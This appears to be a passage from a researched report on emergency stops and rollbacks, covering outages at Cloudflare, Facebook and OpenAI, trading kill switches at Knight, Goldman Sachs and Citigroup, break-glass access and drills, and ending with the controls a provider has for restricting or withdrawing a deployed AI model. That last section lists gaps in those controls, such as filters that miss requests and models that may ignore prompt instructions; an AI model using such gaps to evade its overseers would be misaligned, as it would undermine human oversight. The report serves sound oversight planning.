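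Software suppliers could make rollback work without a connection by keeping the previous file on the computer. The program would set a marker before it first loaded a new file and clear the marker after ten minutes of normal running. If the marker was still set at the next start, the program would load the previous file instead. An attacker might be able to force a computer back to older protection by crashing it, but running older protection for a few hours is probably better than having a computer that won't start.

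### Records that a stopped task has deleted

On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare stopped a faulty task after 50 minutes, but repairing the damage took more than four additional hours. Some of its customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks that it will carry traffic for those addresses. A new task was supposed to delete blocks of addresses that customers had asked to remove. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task left out a value in its request to the database service. The service therefore returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

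| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:56 | The task started to withdraw customers' addresses |
| 18:13 | Cloudflare began to look into failures on one of its own websites |
| 18:46 | An engineer identified the task and shut it down |
| 19:19 | Customers began to restore some addresses themselves |
| About 20:20 | Cloudflare had restored about 800 of the 1,100 blocks |
| 23:03 | Engineers finished restoring the rest |

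The report gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline runs for 5 hours and 7 minutes from first harm to full recovery. Repair took 84% of that shorter period. Stopping the task was still worthwhile, because it had withdrawn 1,100 of 4,306 blocks at about 22 a minute and would have withdrawn all of them within a little over three hours of starting.

Repair was slow because the task had left customers in different states. Most had only lost the announcement of their addresses and could turn it back on from their control page. For about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that linked the addresses to Cloudflare's services. Customers could not restore these themselves, so engineers had to resend the settings to every machine on the network. Reinstalling the previous version of the program would have stopped the deletions but would not have restored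 the deleted records.

Restoring the whole database from a backup could also have undone changes that customers had made since the backup, because the database held both the settings customers had requested and the settings in use on the network. Cloudflare plans to separate the two. It will take regular snapshots of the settings in use and deploy them gradually, like program code, so that engineers can return one customer or all of them to an earlier snapshot almost at once. During a rollback, customers would be unable to change their settings, but their traffic would still flow.

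Cloudflare also plans to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly. A limit of 50 withdrawals an hour would have tripped in just over two minutes at the task's average rate. The right limit depends on how many removals customers normally request, which isn't in the report. Deleting in two steps would also help. If the task had only withdrawn the addresses and kept the linked settings for another week, all the affected customers could have restored service from their control pages.

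### Overload that outlasts its cause

Sometimes a service stays down even when operators have removed the bad version and every record is intact. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded.

Repeated requests are the most common reason an outage continues after a rollback. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A bad release cuts its capacity to 500, so requests start to time out. Each user's program tries up to three times, which can push the load to 2,400 a second. The operators roll back and capacity returns to 1,000, but 2,400 requests a second are still arriving. The servers work through a long queue of requests that have already timed out, so almost every answer comes too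 late and the user's program tries again.

To break this loop, the operators have to turn most users away for a while. If they admit fewer than 333 new requests a second, the total stays below 1,000 even if every request arrives three times. They would have to turn away about 58% of the normal load, wait for the queue to clear, and then readmit users in steps. Restarting the servers can also clear the queue. It's better to prevent the loop by limiting retries. If retries could add no more than 10% to the normal load, the total would be 880 a second, and the service would recover by itself after the rollback.

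Caches create a similar risk. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If a rollback restarts the machines that hold the cache and empties it, the database can receive ten times the load it can handle. Operators can avoid this by restarting those machines a few at a time.

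Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in public incident reports. In a talk on the study, Huang (2022) said they had searched more than 600 reports. The failures are therefore uncommon, but they include at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, including faulty deployments. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

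Operators reduced the load directly in over 55% of the 21 cases. They rolled back a configuration change in only three, and each time they also needed another measure. A network configuration change triggered AWS's April 2011 outage, which lasted nearly 67 hours. Engineers reversed the change, but they also had to adjust policies, reduce the load and add capacity.

Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, recommends Bronson and colleagues' paper but thinks it overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering and health care know such problems well. These failures are still hard to predict in a particular service. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which a server's queue was still full 600 seconds after the extra load had gone. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that engineers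 combine mathematical models, simulations and test services to find the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable.

Until such tools are widely used, operators need a simple rule for a rollback that doesn't seem to work. If errors haven't started to fall within, say, five minutes of restoring the old version, operators should cut traffic rather than install another version, which would take more machines out of service while the rest are overloaded.

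### How often rollback works, and how fast

Liguori writes that at AWS a rollback is often already in progress by the time the engineer on call responds to the alarm. If an engineer needs ten minutes to get to a computer and understand the problem, automation saves most of that time. But she doesn't say how often these rollbacks restore the service or how long they take. Her statement is credible as an account of how AWS works, but another company can't use it to predict its own results.

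The study of metastable failures gives a gloomier picture, but its sample made that inevitable. Companies publish reports on serious outages, and most publish nothing when an automated rollback ends a fault after three minutes. The three cases out of 21 are therefore evidence about long overload failures, not ordinary bad deployments.

In Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 and Google's of May 2025, most of the time passed before engineers had even begun the reversal.

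A company can get better evidence from its own records. For each rollback, it should record when the alarm went off, when the rollback began, when the last machine had the old version, when errors returned to normal, and whether restoring service took any other work. If 46 of 50 rollbacks worked without further help, the engineer on call has good reason to try one first. If the old version was back in five minutes but users waited another hour for service to recover, a faster deployment tool won't help much.

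### Rolling back or fixing forward

Operators can also leave the new version in place until they can install a corrected one, which engineers call fixing forward. They need to find the cause, write a repair and test it while users wait.

Suppose a fix takes 60 minutes, while a rollback takes 10 minutes and works nine times out of ten. If the team tries the rollback first and writes the fix only if it fails, recovery takes 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes on average. This order would save time even if the rollback worked only once in five attempts. But if a rollback might corrupt data and cause ten hours of repairs, trying it first is worse than fixing forward once the chance of corruption exceeds about 7%. Whether the old version can safely read the current data therefore matters more than whether the rollback will work. The team can find this out in advance if it has recently run the kind of test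 AWS uses.

A hurried fix can also introduce new faults. Brooker (2022) describes a trade-off between speed and safety in deployments, and a fix that reaches every machine in ten minutes leaves almost no time to find those faults first.

AWS allows faster deployments for urgent changes such as security repairs, but only after very senior engineers have reviewed the code and the risk. The change still passes through every stage, with shorter waits. The team keeps other changes out of the pipeline as far as possible and watches the deployment closely. AWS's pipelines normally block deployments while an alarm is active, so developers must also override this block to install a fix. A company that has never practised this process may find during an outage that its safeguards delay the repair.

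Fixing forward is better when the new version has written data that the old one would misread, as in the shop that skipped version 2. It may also be better when the release closed a security hole that attackers are using, because a rollback would reopen it. If the faulty part has its own flag, the team can turn that part off, keep the security repair and write the fix without hurrying. Otherwise, the team may have to take the service offline until the fix is ready.

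## Deciding in advance who or what may stop a trading system

A trading firm may not have the few minutes that operators of a failed web service can often take to choose between a rollback and a fix. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so if a manager had taken one minute to approve a shutdown, the positions would have grown by another $150 million. The operators of such a system have to decide before the market opens what justifies a stop. They can build the decision into an automatic limit or give a named person the authority to stop trading without asking anyone.

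### A limit or a person

An automatic limit suits harm that happens fast and is easy to measure, for example by the value of orders sent, the number of messages a second or the size of a position. It acts within a fraction of a second, at any hour. A limit set too low halts the firm on a busy but normal morning, and one that is too high or measures the wrong thing doesn't trip when it should.

People are better than automated triggers at recognising signs of harm that no metric tracks, such as a worried call from an exchange or an error message naming a program the firm no longer uses. Their mistake is mostly to wait, because they look for the cause first or assume that somebody else has to approve the stop.

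Suppose a needless halt costs a firm $200,000 in lost business, a real fault costs $1 million a minute, and staff need ten minutes to find out which they are facing. Waiting costs $10 million if the fault is real, so stopping first is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above 2%. Few people would halt a business over a 2% chance of a fault unless their employer had told them to, so the firm should write the rule down. The rule might require the risk officer on duty to stop trading if positions reach twice their usual maximum and nobody can explain them within 30 seconds.

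Stopping trading should also be easier than restarting it. Several people on duty should each be able to stop it without anyone else's approval, but lifting a block or raising a limit should require someone outside the trading desk. In the example, a mistaken stop costs $200,000 in total, while a mistaken restart costs $1 million a minute.

### What the American rule requires

The SEC already required US brokers to have automatic limits when Knight's accident happened. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers, trade with their own money or let customers send orders under the broker's name.

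The broker's systems must check every order before sending it and block any that looks like a duplicate or whose price or size is out of range, either on its own or combined with other orders over a short period. They must also block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. Knight broke this part of the rule by relying on a screen that showed positions only after the trades.

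The firm-wide threshold matters because separate limits add up. Ten desks with limits of $50 million each can together reach $500 million without any desk exceeding its limit. If the firm can afford only $300 million, it needs a counter that covers all ten desks and can block the next order from any of them. The counter should include orders still waiting in the market.

The rule published in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer can't loosen a limit that protects the broker. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The certificate is weak evidence by itself, because Knight's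 chief executive had signed one in March 2012.

The SEC's market access rule requires procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of such access. It doesn't mention a kill switch, but in Knight's case the SEC took this requirement to include clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Brokers set their own thresholds, and some set them poorly. Inspectors from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, found firms that had set unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and firms that had let an exchange set their thresholds for them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also describes firms that had exempted whole types of order from their price checks, and firms that could not show which systems and limits their annual review had covered.

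### A second stop at the exchange

On 2 October 2012, two months after Knight's accident, the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology, where participants discussed giving exchanges their own kill switch. Several exchanges later introduced one. In the usual design, the exchange adds up a firm's exposure on its market. When the total reaches a level set in advance, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders and rejects new ones.

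Such a switch can work while the firm's own staff are still looking for the cause. But each exchange sees only the trading on its own market, so if a firm has $500 million of unwanted positions spread evenly over ten exchanges, each sees only $50 million. A switch can also understate exposure if it subtracts short positions from long ones. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was only $350 million.

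Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some large trading platforms to keep their systems robust, test them and report serious faults. It generally doesn't cover brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, issued in March 2015, gives brokers guidance on developing, testing and monitoring trading algorithms.

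### Goldman Sachs lifts its own blocks

Goldman Sachs had an automatic stop when its software failed on 20 August 2013, but employees overrode the stop. The firm had introduced software to match customers' orders with its own conditional offers to trade options, which should have stayed inside the firm until matched. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error caused the software to turn the offers into live orders, all priced at $1, and send about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour.

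Goldman checked the prices of outgoing orders, but it accepted a much wider range before the market opened than during the day. The daytime range would have caught thousands of the orders. Another control blocked outgoing messages when they exceeded a certain rate. It tripped, and an employee lifted several of the blocks. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a law blog's summary of the case, adds that staff did this repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes afterwards. The employee worked in a monitoring unit named Mission Control. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

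Goldman stopped creating the orders before the opening and began cancelling those it had sent, but about 1.5 million contracts still traded within minutes. The firm faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges used their obvious-error rules to cancel many trades or adjust the prices. Other firms can't count on this, since most of Knight's trades stood.

A busy morning and a runaway program can both trip a limit on the rate of messages, so somebody has to look at the orders before lifting the block. Here a glance at the prices would probably have been enough to tell which it was. The SEC found that the employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the firm's policy on them. A better design would keep the block in place until a second person, from outside the desk, had looked at a sample of the orders and entered a reason for lifting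 it.

Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised the firm for calculating how much of its capital it was using only every 30 minutes, and for having no mechanism to stop orders automatically if it went over its threshold, although this weakness played no part in the accident. At Knight's average rate, a firm could build up about $4.4 billion of positions between two calculations.

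### Europe's kill functionality

Since January 2018, European law has required firms that use algorithmic trading to have an emergency stop as well as limits on individual orders. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which regulators usually call RTS 6, names this stop "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can stop one source and leave the rest running. A parallel regulation, 2017/584, requires markets to be able to cancel a firm's orders too, for example when the firm's own systems can't. Britain kept its version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

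Cancelling orders would have done little to stop a router like Knight's unless the firm had also blocked new ones. Cancellation works much better against a large order that an algorithm feeds into the market over a whole day, like the one Citigroup sent in 2022.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed that value into the field for the number of units. The order system multiplied the units by the price of the index and produced a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the controls reduced the size of that basket.

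| Step | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket at 08:56 | | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Seven orders blocked on entering the trading algorithm's system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| 242 orders suspended during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10. Even so, it sold an average of $58 million, the full amount intended, about every 35 seconds. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

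The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, but the remaining 6% was still nearly 450 times what the trader had wanted to sell. Citigroup's London order system had no hard block (a limit that traders can't override) on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The London system did block orders for any single stock above $2 billion, but the stocks in the mistaken basket averaged $1.27 billion each, compared with about $166,000 in the intended one. Citigroup later cut the single-stock limit to $250 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British financial firms. At that level, 349 stocks could still add up to $87 billion, so the basket needs its own limit.

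The system also used soft blocks, which a trader can override. It put 711 warnings into one window, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft, and showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to scroll down. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Another control, which suspended orders during trading, was too loose. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold at the start of the Covid pandemic, when markets were volatile, and had not checked since whether the new level was effective. Temporary increases easily become permanent, and FINRA asks US brokers whether they have automated controls to reverse them promptly. If the increase had had an expiry date, Citigroup would have had to justify the higher threshold again or return to the old one.

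The people whose job was to notice the orders did worse than the automatic controls, and only the trader who had made the mistake found it. The desk that normally watched such trades had handed over monitoring to another desk at 08:48 because staff were on leave. The covering desk did not react to 284 alerts, each about an order of more than $25 million. A separate risk team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

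The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, after a discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

### What the latest reviews found

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The briefing's guidance is not binding, but it covers many of the weaknesses at Knight, Goldman and Citigroup.

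ESMA accepts a block as hard only if no trader or desk can override it or get round it by splitting the order. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to a hard block's limits. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring an active step from the trader, such as entering the order again. A trader who has to type "196,000,000,000" is more likely to notice the mistake than one who clicks "OK". Firms should also compare the total an algorithm sends with the original order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

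RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time. ESMA would not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it doubts that an IT department has enough power to challenge a trader. Knight left the response to its emergency mainly to its technology team. A firm that gives technicians the authority to stop trading should therefore put that authority in writing and make sure the traders know about it.

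Some firms now use AI models to generate trading signals, and ESMA asks them to consider the risks of those signals when setting their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested change. Limits on outgoing orders are useful because they work the same way however the model produced its output.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to run each one. In an emergency, staff at such a firm would have to guess who has authority, as Goldman's employee did. The FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).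 The published findings do not cover kill functionality, so they do not show how quickly these firms could cancel their orders.

### When a stop leaves half a trade

A sudden halt can cause a loss, because many trades are made to offset the risk of another trade. Suppose a bank has sold a customer a contract that pays out if an index rises, and needs to buy $100 million of the shares in the index to cover itself. If a kill switch blocks the purchase, a 3% rise before trading resumes costs the bank $3 million.

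Something similar happened at Citigroup in May 2018. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price, which would have left it with no position. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price limit. By the time they noticed the rejected sale, the auction was over. The purchase had pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. It lost the money because staff got round the exchange's block for only one of the orders, when the block had been harmless as long as it applied to both.

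Firms can reduce this risk by stopping in steps. ESMA describes responses that range from halting an algorithm in one market or for one client to withdrawing from the market altogether. A hypothetical firm whose positions normally peak at $60 million might set these limits:

| Total positions | Automatic response | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Alert the trader and the risk officer | Trade normally |
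| $120 million | Reject orders that would increase a position | Reduce positions and cancel orders |
| $160 million | Reject all new orders | Cancel orders |
| $200 million | Cancel all waiting orders and disconnect | Hedge by hand through another broker |

The second step would block a hedge that uses a different instrument, such as buying index futures to offset shares the firm has sold, so a firm that hedges this way has to list the permitted combinations in advance. The third step is a cancel-only mode, which lets staff keep the waiting orders that complete a pair and remove the rest.

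The steps leave the risk officer enough time to stop trading early, but not enough to safely hold a meeting first. At Knight's average rate, positions would grow from $80 million to $200 million in 48 seconds.

The second step also depends on an accurate count of positions. A program using figures as delayed as those on Knight's monitor might keep selling shares the firm no longer held. If the risk officer doubts the count, the firm should disconnect at once and hedge through another broker, using positions that the exchange or clearing house has confirmed.

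## Access, drills and tests for emergency stops

A risk officer with the authority to disconnect a faulty system must also be able to reach the controls. She may have to log in, open a control page and send a command over the company's network. If any of these steps depends on the failed system, she can't use the stop. Engineers call this a circular dependency, because repairing the system requires it to be working.

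### Locked out by the fault

Cloudflare had a control called "global terminate" that could shut off one component of its network worldwide. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes an incident in which staff needed it. A new firewall rule contained a badly written search pattern that used up the processing capacity of every machine handling web traffic. Cloudflare was testing the rule without letting it block traffic, but the machines still had to run it.

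| Time (UTC) | Minutes from the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13:42 | 0 | The rule went out to the whole network |
| 13:45 | 3 | The first alert reached staff |
| 14:00 | 18 | Engineers identified the firewall as the cause |
| 14:02 | 20 | Somebody proposed the global shut-off |
| 14:07 | 25 | A team member carried it out |
| 14:09 | 27 | Traffic was back to normal |

Staff spent the five minutes between the proposal and the shut-off getting into the internal control panel. The panel's login relied on Access, a Cloudflare product that had failed along with everything else. A security feature had also disabled the accounts of some staff because they rarely used the panel. To reach other internal tools, staff had to use a bypass that few of them had practised.

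With instant access to the shut-off, the outage would have lasted 22 minutes instead of 27, so most of the delay came from finding the cause. The shut-off was still far better than the written rollback plan, which required building the whole firewall twice. But the shut-off left customers without the firewall for 45 minutes while engineers tested a repair in one city.

Lack of access caused most of the delay in fixing OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024. That day the company added a monitoring service that overloaded the control plane of Kubernetes, the system that manages programs across its machines. OpenAI says it found the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute that customers first saw minor effects. But engineers needed the control plane to remove the service, and it was too busy to accept their commands. OpenAI called the repair "very slow because of the locked out effect". The engineers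 needed reserved capacity to get their commands through ahead of other traffic, which a spare password would not have given them.

Facebook lost almost every route into its systems on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), maintenance staff ran a command to measure capacity on the backbone, the private network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

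Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, then became unreachable too. Each site hosting these servers was designed to stop advertising its addresses to the rest of the internet if it lost contact with the data centres. This design works when one site has a fault, because users can reach another, but every site had lost contact at once.

Facebook's engineers had lost both their normal remote connection and the separate out-of-band connection meant for emergencies. Many diagnostic tools had stopped working because they relied on DNS. The company sent engineers to the data centres, which are hard to enter and whose routers are hard to alter even with physical access. It says the security procedures took extra time but doesn't say how much.

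The Canadian telecoms company Rogers also found during an outage that its out-of-band network somehow depended on its main one, as the Internet Society reports. It had to send engineers to the equipment. A company can find such a dependency beforehand by disconnecting the main network at one site and trying to log in through the out-of-band network.

### Tracing circular dependencies

GitHub, which stores programmers' code, keeps its own code on github.com. If the site fails, its engineers can't fetch the code they need to repair it, so they maintain a copy elsewhere, along with ready-built packages for rollbacks.

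Other dependencies are harder to see. GitHub gives the example of a database failure that stops github.com from supplying downloads. The script engineers use to try to repair the database may download a tool from GitHub, which fails immediately. Someone reading the script would notice that download, but would not notice if a tool already on the machine checks GitHub for updates before it runs, or if the script calls another internal service that downloads something from GitHub.

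Blocking github.com on the database machines would reveal dependencies on it, but those machines serve customers even during repairs. GitHub therefore puts only the deployment script in a restricted group of processes and sends the group's DNS lookups through a filter. The filter blocks forbidden domains, logs the command that triggered each blocked lookup, and lists every domain the script contacted.

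The block covers only the script, so it would probably miss a download that another service makes for the script. The list of domains would still show that the script had called that service, so engineers could check it separately.

A team without such a tool can trace the dependencies by hand, working through the stop from the first phone call to the last server. For each step, it asks what the step needs and whether the fault could take that away. A hypothetical payment company might write:

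| Step | Normal route | What could block it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the engineer on duty | Company chat | Chat runs on the failed servers | Printed phone numbers |
| Log in | Company login page | The page is behind the failed network | Separate account with its own security key |
| Send the stop | Control page | DNS is down | Script that uses numerical addresses |
| Reach the servers | Main network | The fault has overloaded it | Separate network, or a person on site |
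| Confirm that payments have stopped | Monitoring graphs | The graphs are several minutes late | The bank's count of payments |

The team then has to test each fallback with the normal route blocked, since the fallback may have dependencies of its own.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets named people bypass normal access controls during an incident. Intruders could misuse this access, so companies add safeguards, but each safeguard can slow the response.

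Oracle's *Securing OCI Break Glass Access Best Practices* recommends that one person hold the password and another the physical device that confirms the login. Neither can use the account alone, so both have to be available. If each can respond within five minutes 90% of the time, the pair can do so only 81% of the time. With three holders of each half, this rises to about 99.8%. Both figures are correct only if the holders' absences are unrelated, and a failure of the company's phone system could make all six unreachable at once.

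The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends removing permanent privileges from these accounts where possible and having different people request, approve and use the access. It also recommends restricting remote use, ideally to secure internal networks, but that is dangerous if the internal network has failed. Google has addressed this risk with "panic rooms", secure rooms with backup access to production. Its *Emergency Response* describes how some engineers went to them after a faulty configuration change crashed the company's servers and many internal applications.

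A smaller company could keep a prepared laptop with a mobile connection in a locked room. The room should open with a mechanical key, because electronic locks can fail in a power cut. When a data centre that Cloudflare used lost power in November 2023, its electronic access control system had no battery backup, according to employees cited in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023).

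Someone who only needs to stop a function doesn't need unrestricted access. Google suggests classifying access by the damage it could do if the wrong person had it. Someone with permission only to turn payments off could cause an outage but could not steal money or read customers' records. The payment company can therefore give that permission to everyone on call and require a second person's approval for anything broader.

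Oracle advises companies to raise an alert at every login to a break-glass account and review each use as a security incident. The records should go to a separate logging system that the account's users can't edit. If the logging system is down, the login should still work and save its record locally. Oracle also recommends changing the passwords at least once a year.

Facebook considers better day-to-day security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. It gives no figures, but a company can make its own estimate. Suppose the security controls add 20 minutes to one outage every five years, and each minute costs $1 million. The controls cost an average of $4 million a year. If a break-in would cost $400 million, they are worthwhile when they reduce the yearly chance of one by more than one percentage point.

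Automatically disabling unused accounts, as Cloudflare did in 2019, suits ordinary accounts much better than emergency ones, which people hardly ever use. A monthly test login would keep an emergency account active and show that it still works.

### Cloudflare's reforms after its 2025 outages

Graham-Cumming listed staff's lack of practice with the bypass among the causes of the 2019 outage. Cloudflare found that in both November and December 2025 its security systems had again kept staff from the tools they needed. Dependencies between internal systems added to the delay.

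Cloudflare's November outage also locked customers out of its dashboard, because the login page used Turnstile, the company's own test for telling people from bots, which had failed. Customers who weren't already logged in could change their settings only with an access token for automated use. Prince reports that after engineers had restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes.

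Before the reforms, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's break-glass routes, and these covered few tools. The company then reviewed the tools its staff need to monitor the network, find faults and change production systems. It built backup authorisation for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies (servers that pass requests on). Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. Cloudflare also set up a separate team to keep customers informed during major incidents.

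These measures address the right problem, and the drill gave far more people practice using the emergency routes. But Cloudflare doesn't report how long participants took to get in or how many failed, so outsiders can't tell how much time the reforms would save. Wider access also gives attackers more accounts to target, which makes it more important to record each use of the emergency routes.

### Testing the whole stop

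The most convincing test is to use the stop in production on a scheduled day, through the emergency route, with whoever is on duty. Facebook runs "storm" drills in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone, as happened in October 2021, but the drills helped engineers bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches.

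Cloudflare's earlier tests had a similar gap. It ran its control systems from three data centres in Oregon and had taken two of them completely offline as a test. At the third, it had switched off only the part designed to survive a failure. When that whole site lost power in November 2023, Cloudflare found that services at the other two needed programs that ran only at the third.

Cloudflare tested the loss of the site in February 2024 and found a flaw in the system that sends logs to customers. Engineers had time to fix it before the site lost power again on 26 March. Customers could use the dashboard again seven minutes after that outage, without any action by staff, compared with at least six hours in November, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman in *Major data center power failure (again)*. Drills don't fully explain the faster recovery, because Cloudflare had also moved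 its databases and added capacity.

Engineers can also use fault injection, deliberately causing a fault to see how the system and staff respond. DZone's *What We Should Learn From OpenAI's Downtime Incident* lists it among OpenAI's remedies and gives disabling the control plane as an example. The payment company might block the normal login page and then ask the engineer on duty to stop refunds. It should run the drill on a test system first, then on a small share of production, and set a condition for ending it. Someone outside the drill also needs a working way to end it.

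The company needs a target for the time to stop, which is the harm it can tolerate divided by the rate of harm. If a fault sends 200 wrong payments a minute and staff can handle 2,000 refunds, the target is ten minutes, which the company might split into three minutes to detect the fault, three to decide and four to act. Cloudflare took 3, 17 and 7 minutes for these steps in 2019. Staff who know when a drill is coming will be watching for it, so only an unannounced drill gives a realistic detection time.

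Average times can mislead. Five drills that take 3, 4, 4, 5 and 19 minutes average seven minutes, but the 19-minute drill missed the ten-minute target. The company should find out why.

A few successes also prove little. If a stop fails with probability p each time, the number of successful tests in a row needed to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The company needs 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 5%. After ten successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Few companies can hold 59 large drills, but a program can test the login, the command and its effect every week, as Cloudflare does with its database failovers. People then need to practise only what the program can't test, such as deciding to stop. The formula assumes that conditions stay the same, so the count should start again after a major change to the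 system.

Tests must also cover every type of object that operators might want to stop. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began when staff used a proven kill switch on a type of rule they had never tried it on. The payment company might handle card payments, bank transfers and refunds, each of which can be waiting, in progress or scheduled for later. That makes nine cases, few enough to test automatically. When programmers add a new type of payment, the build should fail until they add a test for stopping it. A stand-down drill for AI agents needs the same coverage of their tools.

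### Evidence to ask for

An assessor who has to judge whether an emergency stop would work should ask for:

- the date and result of its last use in production, with the times to detect, decide and act, and the target for each;
- a list of the logins, networks and tools it needs, and the results of tests with each one unavailable;
- the names of the people on duty tonight who can use it, and when each last logged in by the emergency route;
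- the log of break-glass use over the past year, with the review of each use;
- a list of every type of object it may have to stop, with a passing test for each since the code last changed;
- the faults that drills have found, and proof that engineers repaired them.

If the last of these is empty, the drills were probably too easy. The assessor can also pick someone from tonight's rota and watch that person log in by the emergency route.

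## Withdrawing or reverting an AI model in service

Most people who use a large AI model send their requests to machines that its developer or a cloud company runs, so the provider can change, restrict or stop the model for all of them. The model's answers depend on its weights (the numbers set by training), the software that runs them, the written instructions that go with each request, and the filters around the model. A fault can lie in any of these, and a rollback fixes it only if it restores the right one.

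### The provider's controls, from fastest to slowest

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Behaviour the model can avoid when told to | The same model, which may ignore the instruction |
| Tighten a filter | Requests or answers the filter recognises | Harmful ones it misses |
| Lower rate limits | Use in large volumes | Every request within the limit |
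| Suspend a customer | All use through that account | Other accounts, including new ones the same person opens |
| Route requests to an earlier model | New answers from the faulty version | Any fault the two versions share |
| Withdraw the model | All new answers from the provider's machines | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of earlier answers |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A provider can change it without modifying the model's weights. But companies that build the model into their own products usually write their own prompts, so a change to the prompt of the provider's chatbot doesn't affect their users.

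*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined which controls four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) documented in May 2026. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, while OpenAI also offers a free filter that customers' programs have to call. In an emergency, a provider can tighten a filter on its own servers for all customers at once, but it can't rely on a filter that some customers never call.

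Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 a minute and its Tier 4 allows 4,000, so moving a customer from Tier 4 to the lowest tier cuts the limit by almost 99%, but the customer can still send 72,000 requests a day. Lower limits are useful against harm that needs volume, such as mass-produced spam, but do little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

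Suspending a customer works well when the harm comes from one account. If the account belongs to an app with a million users, all of them lose the service.

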